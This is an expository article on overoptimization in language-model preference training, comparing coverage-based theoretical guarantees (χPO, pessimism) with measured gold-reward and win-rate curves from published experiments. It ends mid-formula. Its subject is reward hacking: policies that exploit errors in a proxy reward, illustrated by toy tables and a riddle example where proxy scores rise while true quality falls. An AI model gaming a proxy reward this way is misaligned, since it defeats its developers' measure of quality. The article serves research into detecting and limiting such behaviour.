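# Coverage-based guarantees and measured overoptimization in preference learning

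## What a coverage guarantee promises and what a gold-reward test measures

Preference learning is a stage of language model training that follows pretraining on text. People, or a model standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Developers have trained summarizers, question-answering systems and general assistants this way. The best-known failure of preference learning is overoptimization, in which further training past some point keeps raising the score that the system learned from the comparisons while the responses stop improving or get worse.

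Theorists of offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good decisions from a fixed body of past data, have proved limits on this kind of damage. Their theorems bound how far a trained model can fall short of a competitor, depending on how well the data covers the competitor's behaviour. Some researchers have used these theorems to argue for replacing the penalty that most preference training relies on. Judging that argument requires distinguishing the quantity a theorem bounds from the quantity an experimenter reports when one method seems to overoptimize less than another.

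### From comparisons to a policy

Theorists call a language model with fixed weights a policy. It assigns each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$. Preference training begins with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a pretrained model already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. The reference policy produces two responses to each prompt, and a labeler picks the one they prefer.

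The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, connects those choices to numbers. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response whose reward is 1 higher than another's wins 73% of their comparisons, and one whose reward is 3 higher wins 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of them. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward.

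In the two-stage version of the method, developers first fit a reward model $\hat r$, a network that outputs one number per response, by choosing the weights that make the labelers' recorded choices most probable under this formula. The fitted number is the proxy reward. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

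The subtracted term is the reverse KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for including it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the ones the reward model saw in training. The second reason relies on the idea of coverage, that a reward model can be trusted only near its training data.

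This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy, $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward factor $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one:

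$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss in one step, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy still contains an implicit proxy reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which DPO can overoptimize just as the two-stage method can. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward consistent with Bradley-Terry has an equivalent of this form, so writing the reward this way loses no generality.

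### Overoptimization in three responses

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization by replacing human labelers with a large, fixed "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labeled by the gold model and optimized policies against the proxies. They then scored every policy with the gold model and found that the score rose at first, then fell as optimization continued.

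A toy case with one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C, shows how that happens. The reference policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The proxy gives A and B their true rewards but wrongly gives C a reward of 2, because C rarely appears in the comparisons. With these numbers, the exact solution above gives the following policies as the penalty weakens.

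| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

At first the policy moves probability from B to A, which raises the true reward. C starts with almost no probability but then overtakes both, because its inflated score increases its exponential weight faster than A's accurate score increases A's. The proxy reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks at 0.78 and ends below its starting value.

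### The coverage coefficient

The toy policies differ in how far they lean on responses that the data hardly contains. The coverage coefficient, which theorists also call concentrability, puts a number on that:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

For the policy at $\beta = 0.25$, response A contributes $0.474^2/0.50 = 0.45$, B contributes almost nothing, and C contributes $0.518^2/0.01 = 26.8$, so $C(\pi)$ is about 27. It is exactly 1 for the reference policy, 1.3 at $\beta = 1$, 2.6 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.5 at $\beta = 0.1$. The χ² divergence of a policy from the reference policy is $C(\pi) - 1$ (some papers put a factor of one half in front).

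The ratio earns its place in the theorems through a short calculation. Suppose the proxy's error on a response is $e(y)$, and its root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy is $\varepsilon$. A new policy meets those errors with different frequencies, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{2}\right]}\;\varepsilon = \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon .$$

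In the toy case the proxy is off by 2 on a response with probability 0.01, so $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which looks harmless. At $\beta = 0.25$ the inequality allows an average error of up to 1.044. The gap between proxy and true reward is 1.035, so the inequality is nearly exact here. It can also be loose. If the proxy had been right about C, the coefficient would be just as large but the error would be zero.

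Coverage is also related to the KL divergence, and the relation runs one way only. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \log C(\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C(\pi) \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

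A policy with $C(\pi) = 10$ therefore has a KL divergence of at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats from the reference policy (a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). Gao and colleagues followed one optimization method farther, to about 10 nats, where $C(\pi)$ must be at least 22,000.

A small KL divergence does not imply a small coverage coefficient. If a policy moves a tenth of its probability onto a response that the reference policy gives once in a million, its KL divergence from the reference is about 1.06 nats, but its coverage coefficient is about 10,000. A policy can therefore incur only a small KL penalty even when the data contains almost no information about it, which is the basis of the theoretical case against the penalty.

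All of this assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses, which does not always hold in practice. Stiennon and colleagues drew the summaries in their comparisons from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and human-written summaries. When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fitting a model to the preferred responses and using it as the reference policy. In either case, the ratio one can compute only approximates the ratio in the theorem.

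### Pessimism

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ask whether overoptimization happens because the data contain too little information or because algorithms waste the information they have. A bandit, the simplest decision problem in the field, shows how much overoptimization can come from this waste. The learner must use past records to permanently choose one of several arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise.

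Say the records hold 1,000 pulls of one arm, which paid out 700 times and whose true rate is 0.7. Thirty other arms have a true rate of 0.4 and four recorded pulls each. Each of these has a 2.6% chance of having paid out on all four pulls, and the chance that at least one did is 54%. So more often than not, a learner who picks the arm with the best average will choose one of these and earn an average of 0.4 a pull instead of 0.7. The records held plenty of information about the good arm, but the learner trusted an average from four pulls as much as one from a thousand.

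*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the standard fix, which is to rank arms by the lower end of a confidence interval. Theorists call this pessimism. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the average of $n$ payoffs with half-width $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the interval misses the true mean. Splitting a 5% chance of failure evenly over the 31 arms makes the half-width 0.06 for the well-tried arm and 0.94 for the lucky one. The low estimates are then 0.64 and 0.06, so the learner keeps the good arm.

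Its guarantee takes one line to prove. Write $R(a)$ for the true rate of arm $a$, $R^-(a)$ for its low estimate, $\hat a$ for the arm with the highest low estimate, and $b$ for any other arm. If all the intervals hold,

$$R(b) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(b) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(b) - R^-(b).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a low estimate never exceeds the truth, and the right-hand one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest low estimate. The final expression depends only on the uncertainty about $b$. Here it is at most 0.12 for the well-tried arm, and that bound would still hold with a million neglected arms with the same intervals. Picking the arm with the highest average doesn't give this protection, because the loss then depends on the worst estimate among all the arms.

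Coverage coefficients show the same thing. A policy that always pulls one arm has a coefficient equal to one over that arm's share of the records, which is 1.12 for the good arm and 280 for each neglected one. Pull counts don't work for a language model, because a long response almost never occurs twice, so pessimism needs another basis. One candidate is a penalty that grows with $C(\pi)$, since the proxy's possible error grows with the square root of $C(\pi)$. Huang and colleagues built χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), a small change to DPO's loss, on this idea.

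### Two kinds of guarantee

Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected true reward, $\hat\pi$ for the policy that training produces, $n$ for the number of comparisons and $\Pi$ for the class of policies that the network can represent. A comparator policy $\pi_{\text{cp}}$ is any policy that the theorem says $\hat\pi$ will nearly match. Leaving out constants, an all-policy guarantee has the form

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C(\pi)\,\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

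and a single-policy guarantee has the form

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_{\text{cp}})\,\log|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

Jiang and Xie prove a theorem of each kind for problems with many successive decisions. There, coverage refers to the largest ratio instead of the average, and further factors appear.

The change inside the square root makes a large difference. In the three-response case, the policy that always answers A has a coefficient of 2, while the worst policy, which always answers C, has a coefficient of 100. The gap is far larger for responses of realistic length. If the reference policy gives each token of a hundred-token response a probability of one half, the policy that always produces that response has a coefficient of about $10^{30}$. No feasible amount of data could make an all-policy guarantee useful for a class that contains this policy or anything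 near it. Even a learner that maximizes the proxy with no penalty satisfies an all-policy guarantee, so having such a guarantee doesn't show that a learner is cautious.

Huang and colleagues describe a single-policy guarantee as "theoretical certification" that an algorithm will not overfit when coverage is poor. This works because the guarantee lets us compare the trained policy with any policy we choose. If the comparator is the reference policy, which has a coefficient of 1, the theorem implies that training cannot leave the model much worse than it began. If the comparator is the best policy reached during training, the theorem limits how far the final policy can fall below that peak. In the toy table, the peak has a coefficient of only 2.6, so a useful bound against it takes relatively little data, and the collapse to zero at $\beta = 0.1$ is the sort of event that the guarantee excludes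 once $n$ is large enough.

The guarantee depends on conditions such as realizability, the assumption that the model class contains the exact object the theorem targets. For χPO, this object is the policy that would be optimal under the true reward with χPO's own penalty. Huang and colleagues note that assuming the class contains this policy amounts to assuming that the reward class contains the true reward. Nobody can check this for a network trained on human judgments. Jiang and Xie observe that when the assumption fails, the bound includes an extra error that more comparisons may not shrink.

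The right-hand side also has to be small for the guarantee to rule anything out. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short of another by more than 1, so a bound of 1.5 is true of every algorithm, including one that answers at random. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. In the bandit example, with three pulls instead of four, Hoeffding's half-width is 1.09, so the interval covers every rate an arm could have. The inequality still holds, and the arm still ranks below a well-tried one, so a vacuous bound can be useful for comparing arms.

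### What a test reports

A proof shows that a bound is true, given its assumptions, but a proof of an upper bound cannot show that experiments will rank two methods in the same order as their bounds. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, one theorem limits method M's shortfall to 0.3, and the best known theorem for method N limits its shortfall to 5. Both theorems could be true while M falls short by 0.25 and N by 0.1. Proving that N is worse requires a lower bound, which shows that N must fall short by at least some amount. Such proofs usually construct a problem on which N does badly, and whether the problems people train on resemble it has to be measured.

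The χPO theorem concerns $J(\hat\pi)$, the expected value of the hidden reward that generated the labels, and it holds with high probability over the draw of the dataset. A gold-reward test comes closest to measuring $J(\hat\pi)$, because the gold model is fixed, it produced the labels, and experimenters can average its score over as many responses as they like. However, the experiments by Gao and colleagues differ from the theorem's setting in two ways. They always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, because sampled labels had given them noisier results. Under Bradley-Terry, a certain win requires an infinite reward gap, but the theorem assumes bounded rewards, so their labels fall outside its assumptions. They also rescaled gold scores so that the initial policy averages 0 and the scores have unit variance, so a bound in the units of $r^*$ must be converted before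 it can be compared with their curves.

A win rate is further from expected reward than a gold-reward score is. It records how often a judge prefers a policy's answer to a baseline's, and it can rank two policies in the opposite order from expected reward. Suppose the baseline always earns 0, policy P always earns 0.2, and policy Q earns 4 on 30% of prompts and −1 on the rest. Q has the higher expected reward, 0.5 against 0.2, but a judge who follows Bradley-Terry prefers P to the baseline 55% of the time and Q only 48% of the time. A correct theorem about expected reward could therefore seem false when tested with win rates.

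The judge's own preferences also affect the measurement. Stiennon and colleagues measured quality as the share of a policy's summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. Their trained policies had learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered the preference for them by about 5 percentage points, though people still chose the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. Without a hidden reward to check against, nobody can say how much of such an effect is real quality. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for χPO, which makes judging cheaper but doesn't solve this problem.

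The theorem and the experiment probably differ most in the point of training they address. The theorem describes the exact optimum of a loss over the whole policy class, while an experimenter scores a checkpoint after some number of passes through the data, which may be far from that optimum. Gao and colleagues described overoptimization as a rise and then a fall in true quality during training, and a theorem about the optimum does not describe that course. A stronger penalty can also slow the policy's departure from the reference policy, so that after equal training one method looks more robust only because it has moved less. A single score per method cannot distinguish slower movement from better resistance to overoptimization. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to record true quality throughout the run and plot it against the distance from the reference policy or the proxy reward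 gained.

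## Gold-reward curves for the reverse KL penalty

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured gold-reward curves for reinforcement learning, with and without the reverse KL penalty, and for best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and uses the proxy to pick the highest-scoring of N responses. The curves are four years old and come from models that are small by current standards, but a theory of overoptimization meant to describe practice should at least account for them.

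### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues borrowed their setting from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. The prompts were instructions of many kinds, and the starting policy was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for two epochs on human demonstrations. The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and 90,000 of these were used to train the proxies and the rest to check them. Most runs optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

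One prompt in the best-of-N runs was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The proxy score cannot fall as N grows, but the gold score on a single prompt can rise or fall, so the curves are smooth only after averaging over many prompts.

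### Two fitted formulas

Gao and colleagues measured distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. For best-of-N they didn't need to estimate it, because the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ whatever the prompt. With the starting policy's gold score at 0, two formulas fit the curves, each with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (this $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the strength of the KL penalty):

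$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{BoN}} - \beta_{\text{BoN}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast that improvement diminishes. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The best-of-N curve falls back to its starting value at twice its peak distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve does so at $e$ times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Measured in KL, reinforcement learning therefore loses its gains more slowly.

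Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. The best evidence for the first is that they chose it after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it still fit the data up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite, but a variant with a finite slope extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score under either method.

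Gao and colleagues' explanation for the fall in gold reward is similar to the coverage argument. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimizing it would partly select for noise, but the gold reward would still rise steadily. The gold reward fell, so such noise can't be the whole explanation. They think the main cause is that the optimized responses drifted away from the proxy's training data, and they attribute most of $\beta$ to that drift.

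The coverage bound does much worse on the size of the effect. Best-of-N makes this easy to check, because its coverage coefficient has an exact form. Rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt by proxy score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of $n$ draws lands at rank $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$. If there are no ties, then

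$$C = \int_0^1 \big(n u^{n-1}\big)^2\, du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac{n}{2}.$$

Increasing $n$ from $1{,}000$ to $60{,}000$ multiplies $\sqrt{C}$, and so the error that the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality allows, by 7.7, but it multiplies the KL divergence by only 1.7. If the proxy score follows the same type of formula as the gold score, which is only approximately true, the gap between them is the sum of a term in $d$ and a term in $d^2$, so it can grow by a factor of at most about 1.7. The inequality still holds, but the growth of its bound is a poor guide to how quickly the actual damage grows.

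### Proxy size and data size

Even the largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. A smaller network may not be able to reproduce the function a larger one computes, so this setup does not ensure realizability, which the guarantees described earlier assume.

Gao and colleagues held the data at 90,000 comparisons and varied the proxy from 3 million parameters upward. For best-of-N, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could hold $\alpha$ fixed across all sizes and let only $\beta$ vary. In both cases $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies were more robust. The coverage bounds, however, get looser as the proxy grows at a fixed amount of data, because they contain the logarithm of the size of the model class, which for a two-stage method means the class of reward models. The results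 and the bounds probably differ because a larger proxy can get closer to the gold reward, and a bound that assumes a perfect fit has no term for that gain.

Small differences in $\beta$ can also move the peak a long way. In the reinforcement learning formula, an $\alpha/\beta$ of 2 puts the peak at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and an $\alpha/\beta$ of 3 puts it at 55. (These ratios are only illustrations, not fitted values.)

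More data also helped, but the coefficients followed data size less cleanly than proxy size. Researchers proposed a law for this relationship in 2026. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The repeated passes did not change the gold score. A bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ has no such threshold, although it may be vacuous with so little data.

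Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, even if they differed in size and training data. They found weak evidence for this in best-of-1,000 scores. This result fits the theorems better, because the coverage argument similarly summarizes the proxy by its average error on the reference policy's responses.

Gao and colleagues also used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the effect of collecting fresh comparisons. If a team splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and trains a new proxy on the current policy's responses before each one, the formula predicts a gain of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ in gold score. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. They did not test the prediction, but it matches what one would expect from coverage, because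 each new proxy learns from the responses that the policy now gives.

### What the KL penalty changed

In theory, a converged run with a reverse KL penalty should have the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. The exact solution from the previous section maximizes the penalized objective, and a policy with the same KL divergence but a higher proxy reward would score higher on that objective, which is impossible.

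Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths, using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward, as the argument predicts, but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger with the penalty than without it. Stronger penalties made the policy settle at a smaller divergence along the same gold-reward curve, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. Because of these results, they set the penalty to zero in all their other runs, though they warned that the finding might be especially sensitive to hyperparameters.

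A KL penalty can therefore still be useful, because a well-chosen strength leaves the policy near the peak, while a run without a penalty may continue past it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that on an ordinary proxy reward, a policy trained with the KL penalty performed much better than one trained without it. This needn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because a penalty that only has the effect of early stopping can still show a large benefit when two finished runs are compared. The same paper found that on a reward model trained to be pessimistic, the policy did better without the penalty.

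The finding also means that another penalty counts as more resistant to overoptimization than reverse KL only if it reaches a higher gold reward than the reverse KL run does at its best point. Beating a reverse KL run that has trained for too long isn't enough.

Their runs without a penalty were still somewhat regularized because they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. These limits also slow the drift away from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues observed that this indirect regularization seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and wrote that they did not know why.

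KL distance is also a poor way to compare different kinds of methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, and it also began to overoptimize at a higher KL. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward. Comparing reverse KL with a different divergence has a similar problem, because the run with the KL penalty is the one trained to keep KL low.

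### Direct methods in 2024

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in DPO and two relatives, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC). All three methods minimize the average of a function $g(z)$, where $z$ is the difference in implicit reward between the winning and losing responses:

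$$g_{\text{DPO}}(z) = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad g_{\text{IPO}}(z) = (z-1)^2, \qquad g_{\text{SLiC}}(z) = \max(0,\, 1 - z).$$

DPO's loss keeps falling however large the difference becomes. SLiC's loss reaches zero once the difference is 1, and IPO's loss rises again beyond that point.

Rafailov and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 92,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the models, which had 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, for one epoch (a single pass through the data) with each loss and seven values of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy. They measured a win rate rather than a gold reward, using GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts. With that sample size, a win rate near 50% has a standard error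 of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip in any single curve means little, but the same hump appeared in many of them.

Quality peaked at an intermediate KL divergence and then fell as the divergence grew. In runs with a loose constraint, it peaked very early. Many 6.9-billion-parameter runs had their highest win rate after a quarter of the epoch, or about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. With only a few checkpoints saved during training, the true peak could lie somewhat before or after that point. Either way, the models were often at their best long before they came near the optimum that the theorems describe.

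IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO and SLiC at the same $\beta$, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference policy and began to overoptimize almost at once. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of policy size when they optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In a direct method the policy also serves as the proxy, so the 2024 result may reflect the proxy-size effect found in 2022.

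Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the 2022 reinforcement learning formula to their win rates. Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't determine which formula is right. Neither formula can hold at large $d$, because both eventually go below zero and a win rate can't.

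Training loss did not predict quality. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in classifying the preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO the relation was weak, and existed only because larger models were better at both. This is a difficult case for coverage guarantees, which start from the error on the data.

A small example from the same paper shows how this can happen. Suppose the data contain two comparisons of responses A and B, with one win each, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. Any policy that also gives A and B equal probabilities minimizes the DPO loss, even if it gives nearly all of its probability to a third response that never appears in the data. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem with a single comparison, and under all three losses it put substantial probability on sequences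 that were not in the data. The example depends on having few comparisons, but when responses are long, every realistic dataset has few comparisons relative to the number of possible responses.

The smaller models' implicit rewards also correlated more strongly with response length than the larger models' did. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't remove the overoptimization. DPO and SLiC produced similar hump-shaped curves with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

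### Several divergences side by side

Neither study shows whether another penalty would do better than a well-tuned reverse KL penalty. A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains language models with several divergences, tunes each one and scores the results by gold reward, but the search was too short to rule one out. Huang and colleagues' test of χPO also relied on win rates.

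The closest match is by Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained Gemma-2B with PPO on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, using seven penalties, including their own based on the Wasserstein distance, which treats replacing a word with one of similar meaning as a small change. They tried eight strengths for each penalty and reported the best-performing model. GPT-4o compared the responses with those of the supervised reference policy and those of the reverse KL policy. The final column gives the dialogue-trained models' scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades.

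| Penalty | Summaries: win rate vs reference | Summaries: vs reverse KL | Dialogue: vs reference | Dialogue: vs reverse KL | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.848 | – | 0.828 | – | 4.000 |
| Forward KL | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.564 | 4.247 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.540 | 0.204 | 0.744 | 0.424 | 4.197 |
| α-divergence (α = 0.5) | 0.724 | 0.304 | 0.792 | 0.524 | 4.256 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.748 | 0.376 | 4.072 |
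| χ² | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.796 | 0.344 | 4.144 |
| Wasserstein | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.616 | 4.272 |

The χ² penalty won 54% of comparisons with reverse KL on summaries and 34% on dialogue. Each win rate comes from five samples of 50 prompts, which gives a sampling error of about 3 points, so the result on summaries is hard to distinguish from a tie, but the loss on dialogue is clear. However, χ² scored higher than reverse KL on MT-Bench, reversing the dialogue result, and there was no gold reward to determine which evaluation was right. The experiment also produced only one score per method instead of a curve.

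The penalty in this test also differs from the one in the theorems. Na and colleagues applied each divergence token by token and summed the results. For KL this makes no difference, because the KL divergence of a whole response equals the sum of its expected token-level divergences. But for χ², if each of 100 tokens has a divergence of 0.1 from the reference policy, the sum is 10, while the coverage coefficient of the whole response is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. A poor result for the token-level penalty is therefore little evidence about a penalty on the coverage coefficient itself.

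Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, did use a known true reward, but in a simulation with 10 possible actions and no language model. They studied learners that collect new comparisons as they go and proved bounds with a constant that depends on the divergence. The constant is 1 for reverse KL and less than 1 for a mixture of KL and χ². The mixture also had the smaller shortfall in the simulation, so the order of the bounds matched the order of the results. But the conditions favored the theory, because the reward was linear in known features and realizability was therefore guaranteed. Wu and colleagues also define the shortfall relative to the best policy under each divergence's own penalized objective, so the two methods were measured against different targets. By this measure, a penalty strong enough to stop the policy from moving at all would give a shortfall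 of zero even though the policy had learned nothing.

The test is simpler to run in reinforcement learning outside language, because a simulator can supply the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) compares two methods that penalize a policy's χ² divergence from a reference policy. The paper's own method trains against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy, and it achieved higher worst-case reward than the older one across the paper's environments. Because both methods use χ², the result doesn't show how χ² compares with reverse KL.

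*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives its baseline the best possible chance by using the divergence that produced the highest true reward. In three environments (a gridworld, a traffic simulation and a glucose-control task), this was the square root of the χ² divergence. For another baseline setting, the paper uses a KL divergence between the distributions of states that the two policies visit, because an earlier paper had found that this divergence performed best. The best divergence seems to depend on the task, and none of these tasks involves generating text.

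## χ²-Preference Optimization: the theorem and its proof

In the two-stage method, developers can replace the penalty in the reinforcement learning objective. DPO has no separate penalty to replace, because its penalty is part of the formula that converts a policy into an implicit reward, so Huang and colleagues changed that formula. The resulting algorithm, χPO, has a single-policy guarantee, and most of the proof builds on the Cauchy-Schwarz argument that links coverage to reward error.

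### A different link between policy and reward

The derivation of DPO extends to a family of penalties called f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average under the reference policy of a convex function $f(z)$, where $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability ratio of a response. The function $z\log z$ gives the reverse KL penalty. Huang and colleagues use $\tfrac12(z-1)^2$, which gives half the χ² divergence and equals $(C(\pi)-1)/2$ on average.

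At the best penalized policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. That condition gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(z) + Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. For reverse KL, $f'(z)$ is $\log z$ plus a constant, which is how DPO reads a reward off a policy. Huang and colleagues add the two penalties together, so that $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2 + z\log z$. The derivative is then

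$$\phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

and χPO is DPO with $\phi(z)$ in place of $\log z$:

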